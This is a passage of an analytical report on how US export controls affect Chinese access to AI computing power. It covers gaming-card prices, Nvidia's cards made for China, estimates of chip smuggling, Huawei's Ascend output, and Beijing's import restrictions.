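When BIS tightened its rules on October 17, 2023, Nvidia told investors in a filing that they covered the RTX 4090 (quoted in TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China*, 2023). News reports called this a ban, but exporters could still use a license exception if they notified BIS first. Although the rule would not take effect for another month, Nvidia and several of its partners took the card off their Chinese online stores within two days, according to Cao in *Tech war*, and prices jumped immediately.

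| Date | Place | Price of an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, at launch | 12,999 yuan |
| October 18, 2023 | Shanghai electronics market | up to 15,000 yuan |
| October 19, 2023 | Shenzhen electronics market | 20,000 yuan |
| October 19, 2023 | Chinese online sellers | mostly 16,500 to 29,999 yuan |
| Before the announcement | United States | $1,599 |
| After the announcement | United States | $1,999 or more |

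Zheng and Fan (2023) reported in *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar* that the RTX 4090's price in Shenzhen had risen 20% in a day and was 54% above the launch price. According to the South China Morning Post, a few online sellers asked for 40,000 to 50,000 yuan, though buyers may not have paid that much.

AI companies probably accounted for little of this first jump. Vendors told Zheng and Fan that demand had not spiked and that people were hoarding cards to resell later. Economic theory predicts this kind of anticipatory buying, but here traders did it instead of users. A trader who pays 20,000 yuan for a card must expect to resell it for more, but the buyer could as easily be a gamer as an AI company.

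A general shortage of graphics cards doesn't explain the jump either. Digital Trends found every RTX 4090 model out of stock at the US retailers it checked, while many other Nvidia and AMD cards were selling at or below list price. The RTX 4080 also became more expensive in China, but by less.

The US price rise of at least 25% makes it harder to measure the rule's effect on Chinese prices by comparing them with prices in other countries. PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms* reported unconfirmed claims that traders in Vietnam were collecting cards to ship to China. If this was happening on a large scale, Chinese demand was raising prices in other countries too, and the gap between Chinese and foreign prices understates the rule's effect.

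### Refitted cards

Gamers have little use for refitted cards, so these cards are better evidence of AI demand than prices are. An ordinary RTX 4090 can fill four slots in a computer. Windows Central's *Chinese GPU recycling factories have a workaround* cited one forum user's account of visiting a factory in late 2023 that was rebuilding the cards to fill two slots, so that more would fit in a server. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) has firmer evidence that such a trade exists, because its reporters traveled around Asia and met independent repair shops that salvage and modify GPUs, but such visits can't establish how large the trade is.

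The only estimate of how many gaming cards Chinese workshops convert for AI use is shaky. In October 2026 a leaked video appeared to show workshops converting RTX 5090s for AI servers, and Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes a report that put the rate at thousands a day. Even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 cards a year, or about 307,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. The Financial Times reported the same month that Chinese tech companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Workshops could hardly have kept up a rate of thousands a day for a year unless they converted most of the cards in that total, or a great many outside it.

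Prices from 2026 are much less useful than those from 2023 for judging the effect of export controls, because graphics cards had become scarce everywhere. By October, custom versions of the RTX 5090 started at $8,500 in the United States, more than four times the card's launch price, according to the same summary. It also repeats a report that Nvidia had stopped making the card, which Nvidia had denied a week earlier. In September, Kinghorn (2026) attributed the coming price increases in China to Nvidia's shift of production towards AI chips (*Both Nvidia's RTX 50-series cards and AMD's RX 90-series cards may go*). Chinese gamers may therefore be paying more because of AI demand in other countries, with or without export controls.

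### The cards that Nvidia made for China

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the RTX 4090D and, a generation later, the RTX 5090D, both with a TPP just under 4,800. New US restrictions in 2025 stopped sales of the RTX 5090D, leaving the RTX 5080 as the fastest Nvidia gaming card on sale in China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*.

The replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, came out in August 2025. Its two predecessors had reduced arithmetic speed, but Nvidia also cut the V2's memory from 32 GB to 24 GB and its memory bandwidth by a quarter. DLCompare's *Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 launches in China with reduced specs* gives a launch price of $2,295, the same as the previous version's, so Chinese buyers paid a third more per gigabyte of memory.

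Gamers lost little performance with the RTX 5090D v2. In *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, the Russian reviewer Воробьев (2026) found the card about 5% slower than the RTX 5090 at high resolutions and wrote that its limits matter mainly in AI work.

Sources disagree about how much they matter there. In *Second best not good enough, says China*, the graphics analyst Peddie calls the V2 "unsuitable for serious AI training or inference workloads". A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times writes that many AI developers in China have been using it for both because they can't get anything better.

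The columnist has the better case about what the card can do. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter fits in the V2's memory with 8 GB to spare. The card's memory bandwidth of about 1,340 GB a second could support up to 84 tokens a second for one user, compared with 112 on an RTX 5090. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a card with only 16 GB of memory. Peddie seems to be thinking of large-scale training, for which both the V2 and the full RTX 5090 are bad choices.

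The columnist's "many" is hard to assess because the article includes no count of developers or cards. "AI developers" would include both someone who runs an open-weight model at home and a company that fills a server hall, and these two use very different amounts of computing power.

### Beijing's import ban

In May 2026 the Chinese government reportedly blocked imports of Nvidia's 5090D V2. Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026) dates the card's addition to the customs ban list to May 15, the day a US presidential delegation that included Nvidia's chief executive left Beijing. The Financial Times based its report on a customs document and two people familiar with the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Chinese card makers also told the Hong Kong site HKEPC that they had received customs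 notices, according to Peddie.

Colorful, a card maker in Shenzhen, contradicted this in June, saying that China had made no such decision and that the company was still making and selling the card (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). The accounts could both be true, since customs had published no notice when the news broke, and a company could go on building cards for some time from chips already in the country. Customs probably did block imports, at least for a while, but without a formal public rule.

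Customs gave no reason. The columnist in Asia Times thinks Beijing wanted to close a back channel to Nvidia's newest technology and push developers towards Chinese chips. Peddie cites speculation that officials resented the sale of a deliberately weakened card at a flagship price. Either way, AI users were probably the most affected. Gamers can switch to the RTX 5080, which is still much faster than any Chinese graphics card, but it has only 16 GB of memory, which leaves no room to spare for the 32-billion-parameter model.

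There is no clear price comparison for the RTX 5090D V2 before and after China blocked its import. The unrestricted RTX 5090 was already selling for $5,300 on the Korean gray market that May, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*. In China, the shopping site JD.com had reported illegal sales of the unrestricted card at 91,999 yuan, or about $13,500. These prices suggest a large premium for the full card, but a few illegal listings are a poor guide to what most buyers pay.

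With the ban, two governments now limit what Chinese AI users can buy. If sales of the V2 fell after May 2026, either government's restrictions could be the cause, so the drop would not mean that these users had no interest in gaming cards.

### Workstation cards in 2026

The largest reported orders are for the RTX Pro 5500, a GPU for professional desktop workstations that Nvidia launched in September 2026 and that meets the US export rules. It has as many general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory, slightly more than an H100 has, according to HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), which cites Reuters.

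Gaming demand can't explain orders like these. They also show a weakness in the exemption for chips that the maker didn't design or market for data centers. Some of the world's largest data-center operators can apparently order a "workstation" card by the million without the card losing its exemption.

The card's price makes sense for buyers who need memory more than computing power. If its TPP is below 4,800, like that of the gaming cards Nvidia made for China, each card has at most 0.30 times the computing power of an H100. Buyers would then pay at least $37,600 per H100-equivalent, more than the H100's release price of $34,000, but only about a third as much per gigabyte of memory as for an H100. Six cards would have just enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, compared with sixteen RTX 5090s.

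A year earlier, Chinese companies had bought few of a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Stan thinks they were hoping Washington would soon allow better chips and lost that hope as the restrictions stayed in place. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), however, reports that several companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands, until China's internet regulator told them to cancel. Both may have played a part. If Stan is right, substitution can lag well behind a restriction because buyers wait as long as they think the rule might change.

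Orders are also a bad measure of computing power. Nvidia warned its partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has an incentive to order a million. Total Chinese orders had passed six million by October and ten million by early December, according to *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), and some of that growth probably comes from this kind of over-ordering.

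The following table converts the reported quantities into H100-equivalents, on the assumption that every card has a TPP below 4,800.

| Quantity | Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming and workstation cards reportedly bought for AI in a year | 1 million | 300,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500: 1% of $70 billion in orders | 61,000 | 19,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500: 5% to 10% of the three companies' orders | 150,000 to 300,000 | 45,000 to 91,000 |
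| RTX Pro 5500: everything Nvidia reportedly plans to make in one to two years | 6 million | 1.8 million |

The 1% figure is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, and the six million figure is from 정. The highest estimate for the RTX Pro 5500 is almost a hundred times the lowest and assumes that Nvidia sells every card to China. Commercial deliveries don't start until early 2027, so these cards supply almost none of China's computing power today. The million cards that companies have already bought matter more for now. Estimating their share of national compute would require knowing which models they are, how heavily their owners use them, and how much other hardware China has.

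There are also early signs that the companies want these cards for training. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and others have found they can train models by connecting large numbers of desktop chips. 정 adds that the tests involved the first and most compute-intensive stage of training small models, and that the cards use more power and cost more to run than data-center chips. This agrees with the engineering tests on gaming cards.

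The timing also suggests that the US rule on renting chips abroad led to some of the orders. The rule took effect in November, and orders grew by at least a few million between October and December. Companies that expected to lose rented H100s and B200s would have had a reason to order hardware they could own. But the first six million orders came before the rule, so it can't be the main cause.

### The H20

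Nvidia followed the same strategy for data centers with the H20, which had weak arithmetic performance but strong memory. ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Hopper-generation chips in 2024, including H20s, and only Microsoft ordered more, according to estimates reported in TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips*.

Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips rose sharply before Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* put sales to Chinese customers in the first quarter at $16 billion, more than six times the figure a year earlier. TechNode (2025) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered about a million chips worth $12 billion, but that only several billion dollars' worth had definitely arrived.

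If all one million did arrive, they would match about 150,000 H100s in total arithmetic speed and 1.2 million H100s in total memory speed. Arithmetic speed matters more for training, and memory speed matters more for inference.

ByteDance's stockpile softened the effect of the H20 restriction. Chen reports in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* that ByteDance had built up about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips, and that Tencent and Alibaba bought some of them after the H20 became unavailable. Such sales move chips to the companies that need them most without increasing the total supply. Washington later allowed H20 sales again, but Beijing urged companies not to use the chip. By July 2026, the H20 was becoming harder to find, and respondents in a survey of 60 Chinese executives covered by Fortune (2026) expected local suppliers to gain market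 share.

### Are hardware thresholds futile?

The best-known use of the H20 is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024. It was then the largest open-weight model of its type, and it matched or beat leading open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 on several tests. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites the model to argue that controls based on hardware thresholds are futile.

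Gupta and colleagues argue that better software lets developers train leading models on chips that fall below any practical threshold. If the government lowers the threshold, chipmakers will design new products just under it, because the Chinese gaming market is too valuable to give up. If it banned every useful chip, Chinese companies would still have stockpiles, smuggled hardware, rented machines and Huawei's accelerators. Gupta and colleagues would rather the government define the harmful uses of AI that worry it, build tests for them and track how well Chinese models perform.

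Their evidence that Tencent trained the model on H20s is mainly Tencent's own statement in the files it released. They also examined the code, which shows that Tencent used Nvidia data-center GPUs from 2020 or later. That rules out gaming cards but not the A100 or H100, and Tencent had openly used A100s for an earlier model. Tencent had little reason to lie about using a legal chip, but it might have had reason to omit any restricted ones.

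Even if Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large entirely on H20s, the example is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. The model uses 52 billion parameters per token, so each trillion tokens of training takes about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H20s would take about six days to do that, and 10,000 H100s less than one. Tencent could compensate for slow chips by using more of them or waiting longer, but either one costs money and delays the next model.

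Efficient software also helps developers with better chips. Tencent saved computing power by activating only part of the model for each token, using 16-bit arithmetic, and dividing the data structures used in training among many GPUs with a Microsoft library. US companies can use the same methods. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the capacity.

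Whether that answers Gupta and colleagues depends on the purpose of the controls. Efficiency gains that everybody shares do little harm if the United States wants to stay ahead. But if it wants to keep China from building a particular military system, its lead doesn't matter once China has enough computing power for that system, and better software lets China reach that point sooner. Gupta and colleagues are mostly concerned with military uses, so their argument is stronger than it would be for competition over chatbots.

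Another objection is that the H20 shows only that BIS chose a bad threshold. Gupta and colleagues themselves put the chip at three quarters of the H100's performance, citing a hardware news site. If that were right, Tencent would have trained a good model on a good chip, which would be little evidence that software can overcome weak hardware. Nvidia's own ratings put the H20's arithmetic performance at only 15% of the H100's, which makes Tencent's work more impressive. But the H20 has strong memory, which the 2023 rule did not restrict.

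Their prediction about chipmakers has partly come true since 2024. Nvidia kept designing products to fit the rules, including the RTX 5090D, its V2 and the RTX Pro 5500. But the TPP threshold stayed at 4,800 while the best chips kept improving. The RTX 4090D had about 30% of the TPP of an H100, the leading chip at the time, while the RTX 5090D had only 13% of the TPP of a B200. Memory rose, however, from 24 GB on the RTX 4090D to 84 GB on the RTX Pro 5500. The thresholds have therefore limited legal hardware much more for training than for inference.

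## Supply estimates: smuggled and Chinese-made accelerators

A Chinese company that wants to train a large model needs data-center chips rather than gaming cards. If it can't rent them abroad, it has to buy weaker legal chips, smuggled chips or Chinese-made chips. Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the uncertainty is large. Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

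### The first estimate of smuggling

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Later estimates build on this one, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

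The estimate comes from a simulation run thousands of times. Each run draws the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders from ranges based on reported cases, then adds up the chips. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 and 6% of the inference capacity. The ranges are very wide, from 1% to 40% for training and 1% to 30% for inference.

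As a check, the two researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' reported stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is hard to believe, because it would mean more than eight months' supply sat unsold while buyers paid well above list price. More likely, some sellers exaggerated their stock, or several advertised the same chips. CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

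The estimate covers only one year and counts an A100 the same as an H100, which is about three times as fast. It also relies heavily on cases that six news outlets uncovered, so it could be far off if those cases were unusual.

### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and converts it into H100-equivalents. It uses two models, one for chips that left legitimate sellers and one for chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should appear in both models, so their totals should roughly agree.

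The first model starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then makes two corrections:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The model's median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents. A quarter of that is about 130,000, so the model in effect discounts more than half of the alleged chips. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 80% would give a total of about 165,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.3 million. The detection rate affects the result more than anything else in the model, but nobody has measured it for chip smuggling.

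The second model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the figure to 144,000. Over both years, the model's median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

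| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, an analysis newsletter | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diverted chips | 2024–2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, chips on sale in China | 2024–2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
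| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The share would be about a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end. The H20s that China bought legally before April 2025 came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers probably supplied around three times as much arithmetic speed as Nvidia's main legal product for China. One reason is that about half of the chips they brought in during 2025 were B200s or B300s.

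These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors mostly from CNAS. Several cases also appear in both of Epoch AI's models. Averaging two estimates narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

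None of the estimates accounts for how many chips each buyer ends up with. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Batches of that size are useful for running models or training small ones, but however large the national total is, somebody would have to gather many batches in one place to build a cluster that can train a frontier model.

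### The cases behind the numbers

Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, and neither has been proven in court. The first concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research group BISI, describes their arrest and another US case from the same month.

| Case | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, United States | $2.5 billion of servers | Arrests and an indictment in March 2026 |
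| Megaspeed, Singapore | 50,000 GPUs not accounted for, worth about $1.7 billion | US scrutiny |
| Server fraud case, Singapore | $390 million | Three people charged in 2025 |
| Second US case of March 2026 | $170 million | Federal case |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

The Supermicro indictment specifies that servers worth $510 million reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at its sites. These counts don't show where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. If none did, the list of known cases would shrink by about 40%.

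Weak enforcement is one reason to think many cases remain undiscovered. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the roughly $55 million BIS spends each year on enforcing export controls.

### Customs and purchasing records

Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on journalists or prosecutors. The exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment, so a large difference between their figures suggests that something is wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling.

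At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the share of newer chips. That is a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in those years. The figures can't be added together, because some of the same servers probably appear in the criminal cases.

The method covers one country and misses any shipment that Chinese customs didn't record as servers from Malaysia. It can also overstate smuggling, since trade statistics often disagree for other reasons. For example, two customs offices may use different rules for a shipment's origin. Published totals for the same trade can differ too. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, while TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU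 Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion.

Malaysia's fast-growing chip imports are much weaker evidence of smuggling than the gap. TrendForce reports GPU imports of $4.9 billion in 2024 and another $6.5 billion in the first four months of 2025. Even if the whole gap were GPUs smuggled in those 16 months, it would account for only 28% of the imports. Data centers in Malaysia could have installed the rest. Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the government began requiring permits to export US-made AI chips or move them through the country. Customs data from 2026 should therefore show whether the gap has shrunk.

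C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual purchases instead. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that were diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

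Those shipments are worth only 0.4% of the Malaysian trade gap, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Its purchasing records cover six months, and it counted only chips that a document named explicitly. The records are more useful for identifying the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Fifty-six chips add almost nothing to China's total computing power, but they can matter if the controls are meant to keep chips from military researchers.

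### How much of the shortfall smuggling filled

The leakage rate depends on how much computing power China would have bought without the controls, which nobody knows. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of around 22 million. China had obtained about 1.2 million legally or from its own factories.

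If China would have had a fifth of the world total, or 4.4 million, without the controls, then the controls left it 3.2 million short before smuggling. Smuggling filled a median of about 21% of that shortfall, and Epoch AI's estimates range from 9% to 50%. If China would have had 30% of the total, the median falls to 12%. Under these assumptions, smuggling weakened the controls considerably, but most of the shortfall in computing power remained.

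### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Chinese chipmakers could fill more of the shortfall if they could make enough chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026. Because Nvidia's chips are on average almost seven times as fast, the gap in computing power is much wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is at most 6% across the estimate's range.

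Epoch AI based the estimate on the supply of memory, which limits Huawei's production. US rules have restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024. Chinese companies anticipated the rules and bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before they took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. These purchases kept Huawei's production growing for about two years after the restriction.

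| Huawei chip, 2026 | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory of a kind made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, and a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally. The stockpile of foreign memory will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It could raise its output by making more chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, which has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB a second, about half the H100's.

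Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The combined memory speed of its chips equals that of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei's chips therefore replace more of the computing power needed for running models than for training them. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and users get less out of the same rated speed.

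Some accelerators counted as Chinese-made contained foreign parts. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Production in 2025 is therefore a poor measure of what China can make alone.

The Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia illustrates these limits. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all in Ascend chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings and power equipment, and its computers use 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

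Horinger is nevertheless large enough to train a good model. At 40% of their rated speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would take less than four days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In practice, the difficulty has been getting so many Ascend chips to work together reliably.

### DeepSeek and training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia hardware, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. At that time, DeepSeek also still ran its models mostly on Western hardware.

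Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has since optimized its V4 model to run on China's Ascend chips. This is good evidence that Ascend can replace Nvidia hardware for inference, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek could have trained V4 without Nvidia.

There are some signs that Chinese chips are also being used for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips run popular models and are starting to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

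Meituan's claim is plausible in terms of raw speed. If each chip was half as fast as an H100, the cluster could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in just over three weeks at 20% of its rated speed. If true, it would still be a big change from the recent past. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known, and only two of them used Chinese chips.

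### Do the controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia has argued for years that the controls give Huawei the Chinese market and give China a reason to build the industry Washington fears. Brookings makes the same case, beginning in 2019, when the United States cut Huawei off from American technology. Four years later, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. According to Brookings, the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 then gave the whole Chinese AI industry the same reason to look for domestic suppliers, and the H20 restriction convinced Beijing that Washington could withdraw permission to buy any US chip.

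Huawei has grown under the controls. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, puts Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $340 million in late 2023 and $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, a 14-fold rise. But demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere, so Huawei would probably have grown quickly without the controls, though perhaps more slowly than it did.

Supporters of the controls point to how little Huawei makes. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, one of Nvidia's latest chips, in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output would be 1% to 2% of the US total, lower than Epoch AI's figure partly because this estimate compares Huawei with all US producers instead of Nvidia alone.

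Feith, who works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also argues that China wanted self-reliance long before the chip controls. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US restrictions. Feith thinks selling China more chips would "subsidize" its efforts to catch up by helping Chinese companies build better models and cloud services in the meantime.

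These examples show that China doesn't need export controls to build a strong industry, but controls may still affect how hard it tries. Chinese firms did more research after the 2007 US export rule. Huawei's output is small now, but critics of the controls worry mostly about what it will be in ten years.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can make. At present, supply limits Huawei's sales more than demand does. If Nvidia's chips disappeared from China, Huawei couldn't get enough memory to make many more of its own this year, so the extra demand would mostly raise prices.

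That could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM, although Nvidia's chips will also do more with each gigabyte. Once Huawei can expand, it will benefit greatly from having customers who have already adapted their software to Ascend. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle, "still nascent", in which shortages push Chinese developers onto Ascend, their work exposes faults in Huawei's software, and better software attracts more developers. The controls on finished chips may therefore help Huawei more at the end of the decade than they do now, unless the controls on memory and machines continue to hold it back.

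### Beijing's restrictions and Nvidia's halt

Since mid-2025, the Chinese government has also kept US chips out, often when the US government was willing to allow their sale. According to the Institute for Progress, it blocked purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, apparently to promote domestic chips. It then held back the H200. The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but none had received any by mid-May 2026.

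Brookings concluded in June that US companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of returning to dominance. The market share claim was soon out of date. Over the following months, several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending in October.

Brookings also claimed that Chinese companies do not need US chips, but that is difficult to reconcile with what they will pay. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's policy suggests that officials see a need too. In July, they reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but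 should use Chinese processors for inference, a split that makes rough engineering sense.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Their combined computing power would nearly equal Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips that smugglers brought in over two years. The 600,000 figure may be too high. At $25,000 each, a typical price for a Hopper-generation chip in Epoch AI's list of cases, that many chips would cost $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. But Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters, or not yet booked them at all.

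On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US licensing policy had not changed.

Beijing's import limits are one likely reason for the halt, because there is little point in sending more chips to a full warehouse. Politics in Washington may be another. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before amid allegations of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that this had increased scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Nvidia is also setting up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Now Finance's *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片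 冇交代原因*. Stopping the sales cost Nvidia little, since licensed sales were about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that quarter.

If Huawei's sales rise in 2027, it would therefore be wrong to credit or blame US controls alone. But Beijing's policy is partly a reaction to those controls. Chinese companies bought about $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, and Beijing's campaign against the chip became serious only after Washington banned it and then allowed it again. That timing supports the view that the ban made Beijing distrust US suppliers. Huawei's production was growing quickly in the same months, though, so Beijing may have waited until it had a domestic chip worth protecting.

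## Usage evidence: renting computing power or owning it

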